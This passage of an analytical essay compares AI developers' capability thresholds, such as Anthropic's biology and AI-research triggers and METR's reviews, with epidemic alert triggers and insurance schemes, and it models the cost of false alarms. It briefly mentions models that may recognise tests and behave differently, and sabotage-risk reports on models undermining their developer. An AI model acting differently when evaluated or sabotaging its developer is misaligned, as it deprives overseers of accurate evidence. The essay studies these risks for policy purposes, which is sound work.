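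Each person worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

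Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with AI did better at the task of keeping cells alive (69% against 55%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a large benefit.

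Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, although coaching from photographs was one of Karnofsky's worries. A determined attacker might use the models much better than these volunteers did.

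Even if the trial had been large enough to establish that the figure was exactly 1.4, Anthropic would not have known whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The threshold is the ability to "significantly assist" people, and nobody had decided whether 1.4 is significant.

Desk exercises suggest much more danger than the laboratory trial does. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did computer-based tasks with or without AI. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, and on a test of practical virology from 5% to 28%. A company that looked only at these results would probably conclude that its models were dangerous, but would probably reach the opposite conclusion from the laboratory trial alone. The trial deserves more weight because it is closer to what the threshold describes, but it tested fewer and older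 models.

Age is the other weakness of a slow trial. When this one began on 26 June 2025, the participants were using Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time the results came out on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had moved on to Opus 4.6. Nearly eight months had passed since the start. If skill in biology were growing as fast as the length of software tasks that models can complete, doubling every four months, it would have almost quadrupled. (Nobody has shown that it grows at that rate.)

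If the trial had found a large benefit, the finding would have stayed useful despite the delay as evidence that the threshold had been passed, because later models are unlikely to be worse. A finding of little benefit applies only to the models in the trial, so a slow trial can't clear the newest model. Quick tests can clear a weak model but can't show that a strong one is dangerous. Neither method settled whether Opus 4 and its successors had crossed the threshold.

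### Biology since 2025

Anthropic has since become more definite about the lower threshold. Its policy now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic accepts that the model has CB-1 capabilities but concludes, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2.

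Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that in the current version, 5.2, Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The lower threshold therefore no longer causes much difficulty. The argument is now about the higher threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon.

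Quick tests help even less there, because the comparison is with leading experts. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, stresses how much Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 it could find was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026.

Anthropic had specialists use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems and had graders mark their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. The graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas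 were.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees. But he objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision. The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, which would look alarming if time saved were the criterion, but the model would look far from dangerous if the criterion were feasibility. Without a criterion fixed in advance, even a company trying to be honest can find a result that supports the decision it prefers.

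### The threshold for AI research

The AI-research threshold has caused more trouble, even though no safety rule stops Anthropic from testing it directly and its staff use the models for research every day. Until February 2026, the lower threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher.

On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore did not rely on those assessments alone, and on the same day published a sabotage risk report, which examines how the model might undermine its developer. Anthropic had promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

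This was a sensible way around the ambiguity. ASL-3 security was already in place, and the sabotage report covered much of what the policy would have required in a written case if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. A company that can carry out most of the response anyway has less need to know exactly whether its model has crossed the threshold.

The subjective assessments were weak evidence, however. Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence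 alone.

METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. Anthropic's rewritten policy deals with this objection by setting its threshold as a rate, which is met when AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The first readings came out almost exactly at the threshold, which makes a crossing hard to judge, even though a rate sounds easier to measure than whether a model could replace a junior colleague.

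Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

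METR then studied the matter for 11 weeks with unusual access, seeing internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

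We should expect a range that wide from this kind of measurement. Suppose a company's models used to gain one point a month on some index of ability. At exactly double that pace, they gain 12 points in six months. A measured gain of 11 points would put the acceleration at 1.83 times and a gain of 13 would put it at 2.17, so an error of one point determines whether the trigger fires. The baseline matters just as much. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress between 2018 and 2024, whereas Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes METR's headline comparison as one with Anthropic's own pace a year earlier.

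METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which should come before the danger does. The dispute is over whether to treat the threshold as crossed when this is uncertain. Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, its own private estimate would have been enough reason to act as though the threshold had been crossed.

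When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. This time Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's estimate from a few days before. He has a good case that nobody could rule out a crossing, but the range of 1.1 to 2.9 doesn't show that one had happened, and the lower figure of 1.4 is evidence against it.

Outsiders can do little to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. It adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations even for people who had seen it.

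### Where the thresholds stood in late 2026

These are the main decisions so far, including two that other companies made in the autumn of 2026.

| Model and date | Threshold | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Weapons help for people with basic training | Treated as crossed |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | The same | Ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology | Treated as crossed |
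| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | All the work of a junior AI researcher | Judged not crossed, with growing difficulty |
| Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Declared crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Known weapons (CB-1) | Declared crossed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate | No significant end-to-end acceleration found |
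| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Judged not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Two years of AI progress in one | Judged not crossed; disputed |

Astra comes closest to what supporters of if-then commitments had hoped for. It was publicly in the zone of ambiguity for only 25 days, between OpenAI's first announcement in August and its confirmation in September. Anthropic's models had been in that zone for biology for at least nine months when Anthropic described it in February 2026.

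The difference probably comes from how closely a test can imitate the danger. A tester can give a model a copy of real, well-defended software and see whether it breaks in. This is the dangerous act itself, performed on a machine the tester controls, though that control can fail, as it did at Hugging Face. The test takes hours or days, needs few people and has a clear result. Nobody can do the same with a pathogen. Research progress only shows up over months, during which the company changes its staff, chips and methods as well as its models.

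Companies can recognise a crossing fairly quickly in cybersecurity, but they recognise it late in biology. For AI research, they can't yet say with any confidence whether they have crossed the threshold.

### Why a low score can mislead

A test result depends on how hard the tester tried to get the model to perform at its best. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without changing the policy. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy called for.

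The three days hardly matter, and Anthropic used them to improve the tests. It also judged the new autonomy tasks to be better than the old ones. The missing techniques are more serious. They included letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten attempts, the model succeeds at least once about 65% of the time, and with twenty, about 88%.

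Whether an attacker could benefit in the same way depends on the task. Someone looking for a software flaw can run a thousand attempts overnight and see at once which one worked, while someone growing cells may need a week to find out that the advice was wrong. A test that allows one attempt therefore understates the danger more in cybersecurity than in biology.

The buffer lapse had a different cause. Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. It believed that the danger was minimal while abilities were improving smoothly. That may have been right in 2024, but the best-known buffer in the industry was still partly a guess. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. This should improve the tests, but each one now has to provide warning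 for twice as long.

Both faults make a miss more likely than a false alarm. Poor technique lowers the score, and a company that doesn't know how wide its buffer is may discover too late that it was narrow. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these faults, since outsiders would have had little chance of finding them.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

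High scores are also a problem, because a test that the newest models have nearly solved can't measure further progress. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, says this is why Anthropic became less confident about AI research. The company still rated the risk low, but its best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Based on METR's tests of public models, they concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

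Outside testers can correct for some of this, but they often work with the company's own numbers, so they are less likely to catch a bad measurement than a bad argument. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

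### What evidence would narrow the zone

In biology, the most direct improvement would be a bigger trial. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in 2025, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%. They would need about 500 people by the usual formula (250 in each group), more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial of that size is expensive for one laboratory but not for an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend.

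Researchers can also learn more from each participant. Only nine people completed the core tasks in the 2025 trial, but every participant made some progress, and counting the steps they reached revealed a pattern that wasn't visible in the final results. Testing a threshold defined by steps completed would take fewer people than testing one defined by finished viruses. Its weakness is that someone can complete most of the steps without producing a weapon.

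Making trials larger does not produce results sooner. To reduce the delay, laboratories could run trials continuously and give each new model to a new group of novices as soon as it appears, as medical researchers do when they add new drugs to a trial already under way. If the same models also took the quick tests, researchers would gradually learn how test scores relate to novices' success in the lab. A company could then use a quick test to roughly estimate, on the day a model was ready, how much it would help novices. Learning this relationship would take several generations of models, and it might change as people became better at using AI.

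For AI research, METR recommended larger staff surveys with better questions and more finely graded answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier notice of progress. Publishing more of the data would also help. Anthropic has a real reason for secrecy, because details of how it speeds up research could help competitors do the same, which would add to the risk. But an index of its models' abilities over time, published without the methods behind it, would reveal much less.

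The easiest improvement, which needs no new data, would be for a company to write down a rule before testing a model. The rule would state which measurements count, over what period and against what baseline, what result would mean that the model had crossed the threshold, and what the company would do if the range of estimates included the threshold. If Anthropic had published such a rule in the spring of 2026, its August estimate of just under 2 would have had a definite consequence.

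## Do pre-set triggers fire in time? The epidemic record

Several of the best-known epidemic triggers have fired late or not at all, even though epidemics should be a favourable test for pre-set triggers. Officials know roughly what they are looking for, and outbreaks recur often enough for them to learn from mistakes. A laboratory can usually tell within days whether a patient has Ebola, whereas Anthropic spent at least nine months unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

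Madhav and colleagues say a trigger should have five qualities. It should be simple enough for people to predict when it will fire, and transparent, so that everyone involved can see the data and repeat the calculation. It should also be objective, based on something people can measure consistently. An outsider should be able to verify the result, and everyone should have agreed on the trigger beforehand. These qualities prevent disputes about whether a condition has been met, but they don't make a trigger fire early. They can even delay it, because the evidence that is easiest to verify, such as a laboratory result or a death, is often the last to arrive.

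Madhav and colleagues imagine an insurance policy that pays out after 20 deaths from Nipah virus. Forty people fall ill. Twenty recover, 19 die within three weeks, and the last patient dies a week later. This 20th death triggers the payout, but the outbreak is over, so the money can't help contain it. The money can still cover what the country has already spent or pay for staff to watch for new cases.

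### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) was a real scheme with a similar weakness. The World Bank launched it in 2016, after donors had been slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa. From July 2017 it held up to $425 million of insurance, about three-quarters of it in bonds. Investors who bought the bonds earned interest for three years but would lose some or all of their money if an epidemic met the conditions. For COVID-19, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives these conditions, which all had to hold at once:

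| Measure | Level required |
|---|---|
| Cases | A running total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries eligible for World Bank lending |
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Confirmation | More than 20% of cases confirmed |
| Spread | More than one country with at least 20 deaths each |
| Growth | Exponential growth in cases in countries eligible for World Bank lending |

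The 12-week wait alone ruled out an early payment. It ended on 24 March 2020, counting from 31 December 2019, when the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Deaths are also a slow measure. If a disease kills 1% of the people it infects, 250 deaths mean that about 25,000 people caught it some weeks ago, and many more have probably caught it since.

The growth condition added further delay. AIR Worldwide, an independent firm, calculated growth from two weeks of data at a time and reported the result three days later. Cases first met the condition on 31 March, but AIR's report was dated 16 April, and the insurance triggered the next day.

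The conditions were met eleven weeks after the WHO declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January. (Madhav and colleagues put the gap at about five weeks because they date the declaration to 11 March, when the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic.) There were fewer than 8,000 confirmed cases worldwide on 30 January and, by the World Bank's figures, about 750,000 when the conditions were met.

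On 27 April the PEF's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 of the poorest countries, an average of about $3 million each. All of the money had reached them by 30 September, eight months after the WHO's declaration.

In the PEF's defence, the World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62% of the world total. By that measure, the money came early. But Meenan (2020) notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe international crisis had been clear much sooner. The low count may also reflect how few people those countries could test.

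Meenan traces much of the delay and complexity to the growth condition. Case counts are erratic early in an outbreak, and a 12-week window smooths them but delays the result. Meenan suspects that cost was another reason for the condition, since making a payout less likely makes the insurance cheaper. Madhav and colleagues suggest that the condition may have been meant to show that an epidemic was still getting worse, and that the money would therefore still be needed when it arrived.

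Each extra condition also gave the insurance another way to fail. If six independent conditions each had a 90% chance of being met by a certain date, all six would be met only 53% of the time. Real conditions tend to be met together, so the actual chance is higher, but Meenan thinks a slightly different pattern of cases could easily have stopped the PEF from paying at all. The bonds matured on 15 July 2020, and the World Bank did not renew them. If the pandemic had started three months later, they would probably have matured before the conditions were met.

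Judged by the five qualities, the PEF's trigger was pre-agreed and used measurable data, but Madhav and colleagues fault it on simplicity, transparency and ease of verification. Outsiders could not easily repeat the growth calculation. Fixing these faults would have reduced the mistrust, but a clear 12-week rule would have been just as slow.

### The Ebola epidemic that did not qualify

The insurance had already failed to pay for the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic centred on North Kivu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people. The PEF's insurance covered only epidemics that spread across several countries, and this one stayed almost entirely within one. Madhav and colleagues argue that critics should have blamed the definition of the event, because the trigger worked as its designers intended. This defence of the designers is fair, but the trigger still missed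 the epidemic.

They also warn against designing a trigger for whichever disaster happened last. The PEF partly avoided this mistake by covering viruses, such as Rift Valley fever, that had not yet caused a large emergency. But its requirement of cross-border spread fitted the West African epidemic much better than the next large epidemic.

The PEF's other part, the cash window, did pay for North Kivu. This was a smaller pot of donors' money that a steering body could spend at its discretion. It paid $11.4 million in 2018 for the country's ninth Ebola outbreak and $50 million in 2019 for North Kivu, the tenth. Meenan reports that the steering body approved the first payment in May 2018, the month the ninth outbreak was declared. The North Kivu outbreak began in August 2018 but got nothing from the window until the following year. The steering body could therefore fund an outbreak that the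 rule had missed, but it didn't always do so quickly.

Neither window could pay a country the disease had not yet reached, even if it bordered a badly affected one. Madhav and colleagues think paying neighbours early could work well but would be hard to justify politically while the affected country was short of money.

### One confirmed case, two weeks late

The rule that one confirmed case counts as an Ebola outbreak has all five qualities. It still fired late in 2026 because the test used to confirm cases targeted a different virus.

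The first known suspected case was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April and died in Bunia, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Officials quickly grew suspicious. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, head of the national biomedical research institute, told Michigan Public (2026) that the laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April. The results were negative because the laboratory used GeneXpert, which can't detect Bundibugyo virus. More samples tested negative a couple of weeks later.

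On 5 May, the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). Local reports already put deaths at around 50, according to Magome (2026) in *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say*. A response team investigated on 13 May, and two days later the laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

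Fifteen days had passed between the first negative test and the confirmation. The country had 51 confirmed cases on 20 May, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counts 4,665 by 12 August. The number doubled about every 13 days on average, though part of the rise was testing catching up with earlier infections. At that rate, an epidemic more than doubles during a fifteen-day delay.

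A trigger based on symptoms and unexplained deaths could have fired by 5 May. It would also have fired for malaria and several other infections in the region that look like Ebola at first. But the early suspicion was right, and the negative test probably weakened it. Officials using a precise test need to know which dangers it can't detect, or a negative result may falsely reassure them.

Nuzzo (2026) points out in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* that researchers had known about Bundibugyo virus for nearly two decades and tests for it existed, but they were not ready where the outbreak began. Nuzzo wants laboratories to prepare for whole families of viruses and for groups of symptoms, because a system that struggles to detect a known virus is unlikely to cope with a new one.

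Uganda's experience was very different. A man who had travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo entered a hospital in Kampala on 11 May, and a Ugandan laboratory identified Bundibugyo virus on 15 May, the day after he died. When only two cases had been confirmed, the government postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people. allAfrica's *WHO Defends Uganda's Early End to Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports that Uganda had 20 confirmed cases in total, most of them imported. By 2 December, the WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths across the border.

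Early detection can't explain all of that difference. The Congolese outbreak had been spreading undetected for weeks in an area with armed conflict and a highly mobile population, while Uganda dealt mainly with travellers and learned almost at once which virus it faced. But the difference is still good evidence that a one-case trigger can fire in time when the test works and the authorities act on the result.

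Uganda also departed from a pre-set rule by declaring its outbreak over before the usual 42 days had passed. The WHO's regional director defended the decision, citing how well the country had contained the virus. But a good result doesn't show that ending the count early was safe. Monitoring continued until late August.

### Emergencies declared by judgement

Declaring a PHEIC requires much more judgement than applying the one-case rule. The WHO's Director-General must decide whether an event is extraordinary, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it needs a coordinated international response. These criteria are agreed in advance but contain no numbers. The WHO's emergency committees, which advise on these decisions, have applied the criteria inconsistently, according to an analysis cited by Madhav and colleagues.

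Laboratory tests confirmed Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, which met the one-case rule, and the WHO reported the outbreak that month. But the WHO did not declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), the alert meant to mobilize an international response, until 8 August, after more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths.

During the North Kivu epidemic, the WHO's committee met three times without recommending a PHEIC, the last time after the virus had reached Uganda. The WHO declared one in July 2019, almost a year into the outbreak. In 2026 it declared one two days after laboratory confirmation, and WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the two cases in Uganda as one of the reasons. There were good grounds for treating the two epidemics differently, such as the lack of an approved vaccine for Bundibugyo virus, when one had been available in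 North Kivu. Still, few people could have predicted both decisions from the criteria alone.

Judgement was quick in 2026 because the Director-General declared a PHEIC before convening the committee. According to the WHO (2026), no Director-General had done this before. The committee met two days later and agreed. A numerical rule might have been slower, since there were only ten confirmed cases at the time and most of the concern was about undetected cases.

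Mpox is an example of the opposite. The WHO declared a PHEIC for it in 2022 and again in August 2024. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the findings of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response on the period between the two declarations. By 2023 cases were rising and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact, but "nobody was really listening until August 2024", according to Els Torreele, who wrote the panel's report. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, thinks any such declaration already comes too late for many people.

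Clark and Torreele would rather spend the money on local clinics and on helping communities report outbreaks. This would also improve triggers, because a threshold can't fire on cases that nobody reports. But they still want someone to announce when an outbreak is out of control. The first mpox declaration shows that an alert does not guarantee a response where it is most needed. Wealthy countries rolled out vaccines after 2022, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at the centre of the epidemic, had none.

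The WHO's member states have since amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, which took effect in September 2025. In May 2026 the Director-General considered whether the Ebola epidemic qualified and decided that it did not. The new level may help to distinguish a global threat from a regional one, but it provides no earlier warning because it sits above the PHEIC.

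A late PHEIC can also delay money, because a fund that waits for one can't act until the WHO declares it, even if the fund's own rule is simple. The Pandemic Fund (2025), which helps poorer countries prepare for epidemics, makes a PHEIC the main trigger for considering emergency finance. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, set up a $500 million fund in 2024 that also relies heavily on PHEIC declarations. A review for the G20 of the COVID-19 response found that complex triggers and the need for emergency declarations had slowed funding.

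### Thresholds that come from past epidemics

Meningitis has one of the oldest numerical triggers, and it works in two steps. Under 2014 WHO guidance for sub-Saharan Africa, a district of 100,000 people reaches the alert threshold at three suspected cases in a week. Health workers then investigate, take samples and prepare. The district reaches the epidemic threshold at ten cases in a week, and mass vaccination may follow if the vaccine works against the strain.

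The buffer between three cases and ten is a factor of 3.3. That gives the district about three and a half weeks to prepare if cases double every two weeks, but only 12 days if they double every week. Officials can judge whether that is enough time because they have decades of weekly counts, which show how fast past epidemics grew and how often a district with three cases went on to have ten.

Insurers can use the same thresholds. African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, has a policy for Senegal that is triggered by the number of districts in the alert or epidemic phase for meningitis, and by the number of laboratory-confirmed cases for Ebola and Marburg. Madhav and colleagues single out this scheme as designed to pay very early, but warn that case counts are uncertain at that stage.

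Alcayna and colleagues looked for ways to act earlier still. They reviewed the practice of the Red Cross, UN agencies and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) since 2014 and sorted the possible triggers for outbreaks into four types:

| Trigger | Lead time | Certainty of an outbreak | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected or confirmed cases | Days | High | One confirmed case of cholera |
| Forecast of extreme weather | 3–10 days | Depends on how closely the weather and the disease are linked | Cyclones in Mozambique |
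| Risk factors such as flooding or displacement, combined with case counts | Possibly weeks | Rises as cases come in | Cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| Statistical forecast of an outbreak | Weeks to months | Depends on the model | Dengue in Colombia |

The cholera plan, the first of its kind to go into operation for outbreaks, can release up to $750,000 in each of its three scenarios. It fired twice in 2023, in North Kivu's Nyiragongo health zone in January and in Kiambi, Tanganyika province, in June. The money paid for finding and confirming cases quickly, treating patients and sending teams to the areas around them to stop the spread. Both times the trigger was an unusual number of cases over three weeks in a province where cholera is endemic. The scenario that could have given warning before cases appeared, a flood or a sudden movement of people, produced neither activation.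 So far, the plan has worked as a faster response to outbreaks that had already begun.

Mozambique's cyclone trigger can fire before anyone is ill. The Red Cross based the threshold on the damage done by earlier storms and expects a cyclone that strong about once every five years, so it can budget for activations at that rate. Alcayna and colleagues report strong evidence that cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases become more likely after floods and cyclones, but mixed evidence for diseases spread by insects and other carriers. The same forecast could therefore be a good trigger for handing out water-purification tablets but a poor one for distributing mosquito nets.

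Statistical forecasts give the longest notice. The ENDCast system estimates the chance of a dengue outbreak in each department of Colombia up to six months ahead. It defines an outbreak as more cases than in 75% of past years for the same month, so about a quarter of past months count as outbreaks, which gives forecasters a base rate. An agency decides how high the probability must be before it acts. But Alcayna and colleagues think such models usually need at least ten years of records, and in 2025 no humanitarian organisation was using one to release money. MSF had a decade of malaria data for Lankien, in South Sudan, but was still working towards a plan for acting on its forecasts.

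Alcayna and colleagues recommend that every system use case counts as a basic trigger and add earlier signs where possible. Because early action may well prove unnecessary, weather and other risk factors can trigger cheap measures over a wide area. Confirmed cases can then direct more expensive help to particular communities.

### Whether acting earlier reduced cases

It is hard to say how many infections any of these triggers has prevented. Alcayna and colleagues argue that early action can avert cases, but they leave evaluating the results to later work and give no estimate for either cholera activation. Madhav and colleagues cite growing evidence that responding early to disasters brings large benefits. That evidence supports acting quickly in general, but it doesn't show how much a pre-set trigger adds to what attentive officials would have done without one.

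Numerical triggers would let researchers fairly compare health zones just above the threshold, which got the money, with similar zones just below it, which didn't. If the funded zones had smaller outbreaks, the early money would be the most likely reason. Two activations are far too few for this comparison, but a scheme that ran for years across many zones could show whether early money helps.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

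Epidemics and AI abilities can both grow exponentially, so the harm from a delay depends on how many doublings occur during it. Ebola cases doubled a little more than once in the fifteen days lost in Bunia. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it doubles one and a half times during six months spent building safeguards. At these rates, AI abilities grow more slowly than Ebola cases, but people also respond to AI more slowly.

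GeneXpert's failure is also relevant to AI, because AI evaluations likewise reveal little about dangers that nobody has thought to test for. For AI, Nuzzo's proposal to prepare for families of viruses would mean testing for broad abilities as well as particular threats.

The five qualities also apply to AI triggers, but most current ones meet them less well than the PEF's triggers did. The World Bank's conditions were complicated, but an independent firm decided whether an epidemic had met them, whereas AI companies judge their own models. Triggers based on the number of training operations are simpler and more objective, but even a trigger that everyone can verify may measure the wrong thing.

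The comparison is weakest on calibration. Madhav and colleagues recommend testing a draft trigger against past epidemics to see which would have set it off, then adjusting it and testing again. For rare events, designers can use simulated epidemics modelled on real diseases. AI companies have no past catastrophes, so testing a new threshold against their older models could reveal false alarms but not misses. To look for misses, they would have to invent scenarios, and the results would depend on whether they had imagined the right ones.

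A positive test for Ebola also means that someone is already ill and may infect others, whereas a model can test positive for the ability to help make a weapon before it has harmed anyone. Capability thresholds are therefore more like the flood and displacement triggers for cholera than the one-case rule. Like those cholera triggers, they can fire before there are any victims, but it is then harder to know whether harm would have followed.

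AI developers have one advantage over health ministries. A virus keeps spreading while officials wait for a laboratory result, but a company can stop training its model until the tests are finished. This can create lead time that the trigger didn't provide, as it did when OpenAI paused work on Astra. But a pause can't recall weights that someone has stolen or the company has published, and rivals' models continue to improve in the meantime.

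## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

If a company pauses training to wait for test results and its model turns out to be harmless, the company has lost a few weeks of work and perhaps some of the trust its next warning will depend on. The basic cost-loss rule counts the wasted response but not the lost trust.

### Adding lost trust to the cost-loss rule

Let k be the cost in trust of one false alarm. Acting costs C whatever happens, plus k if the danger does not follow, which has a probability of 1 − p. Doing nothing still has an expected cost of p × L. So acting is the cheaper choice when C + (1 − p) × k is less than p × L, or in other words when

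p > (C + k) / (L + k).

With C = 1 and L = 100, including k = 10 raises the threshold from 1% to 10% (11/110). The number of false alarms worth accepting for each true one, (L − C) / (C + k), falls from 99 to 9.

| Cost in trust, k | Break-even probability | False alarms worth accepting per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99 |
| 1 | 2% | about 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | about 50% | about 1 |

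Two people who agree on the danger, the cost of responding and the size of the loss can still set thresholds that differ by a factor of fifty because they disagree about k.

Suppose one false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to respond to the next real alarm. On average, they lose about a tenth of the 99 that responding would have saved, so k is about 10, or about 1 for each percentage point. If people forget the false alarm before the next real danger, k is close to zero. If several real dangers arrive while they still remember it, k is several times larger.

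Misses can also damage trust. If the trust lost in each miss is valued at m, the threshold becomes (C + k) / (L + k + m). With k = 10 and m = 100, it falls back to about 5%, so a forecaster who worries only about false alarms will warn too rarely.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) presents a fuller model, in which fewer people respond if the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. When the cost of acting (C) is 1% of the loss it would prevent (L) and people mind false alarms only slightly, the best threshold can be about 30%. In that example, 40% of people would respond if the forecaster warned at 1%, and 79% would respond if the forecaster waited for 30%. Raising the threshold from 1% to 30% more than halves the expected cost.

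That result assumes that the forecaster is often confident of danger. If confident forecasts are rare and people mind false alarms a lot, the best threshold reduces the expected loss by less than 5%, because a forecaster who waits for near certainty hardly ever warns anyone. AI catastrophes are probably closer to this case. So even if k is large, waiting for strong evidence before warning people may not help much.

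### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 a new swine influenza virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen fell ill and one of them died. Blood tests suggested the virus had infected more than 200. Health officials had no agreed threshold for a response, but they knew the virus could pass from person to person, and some feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

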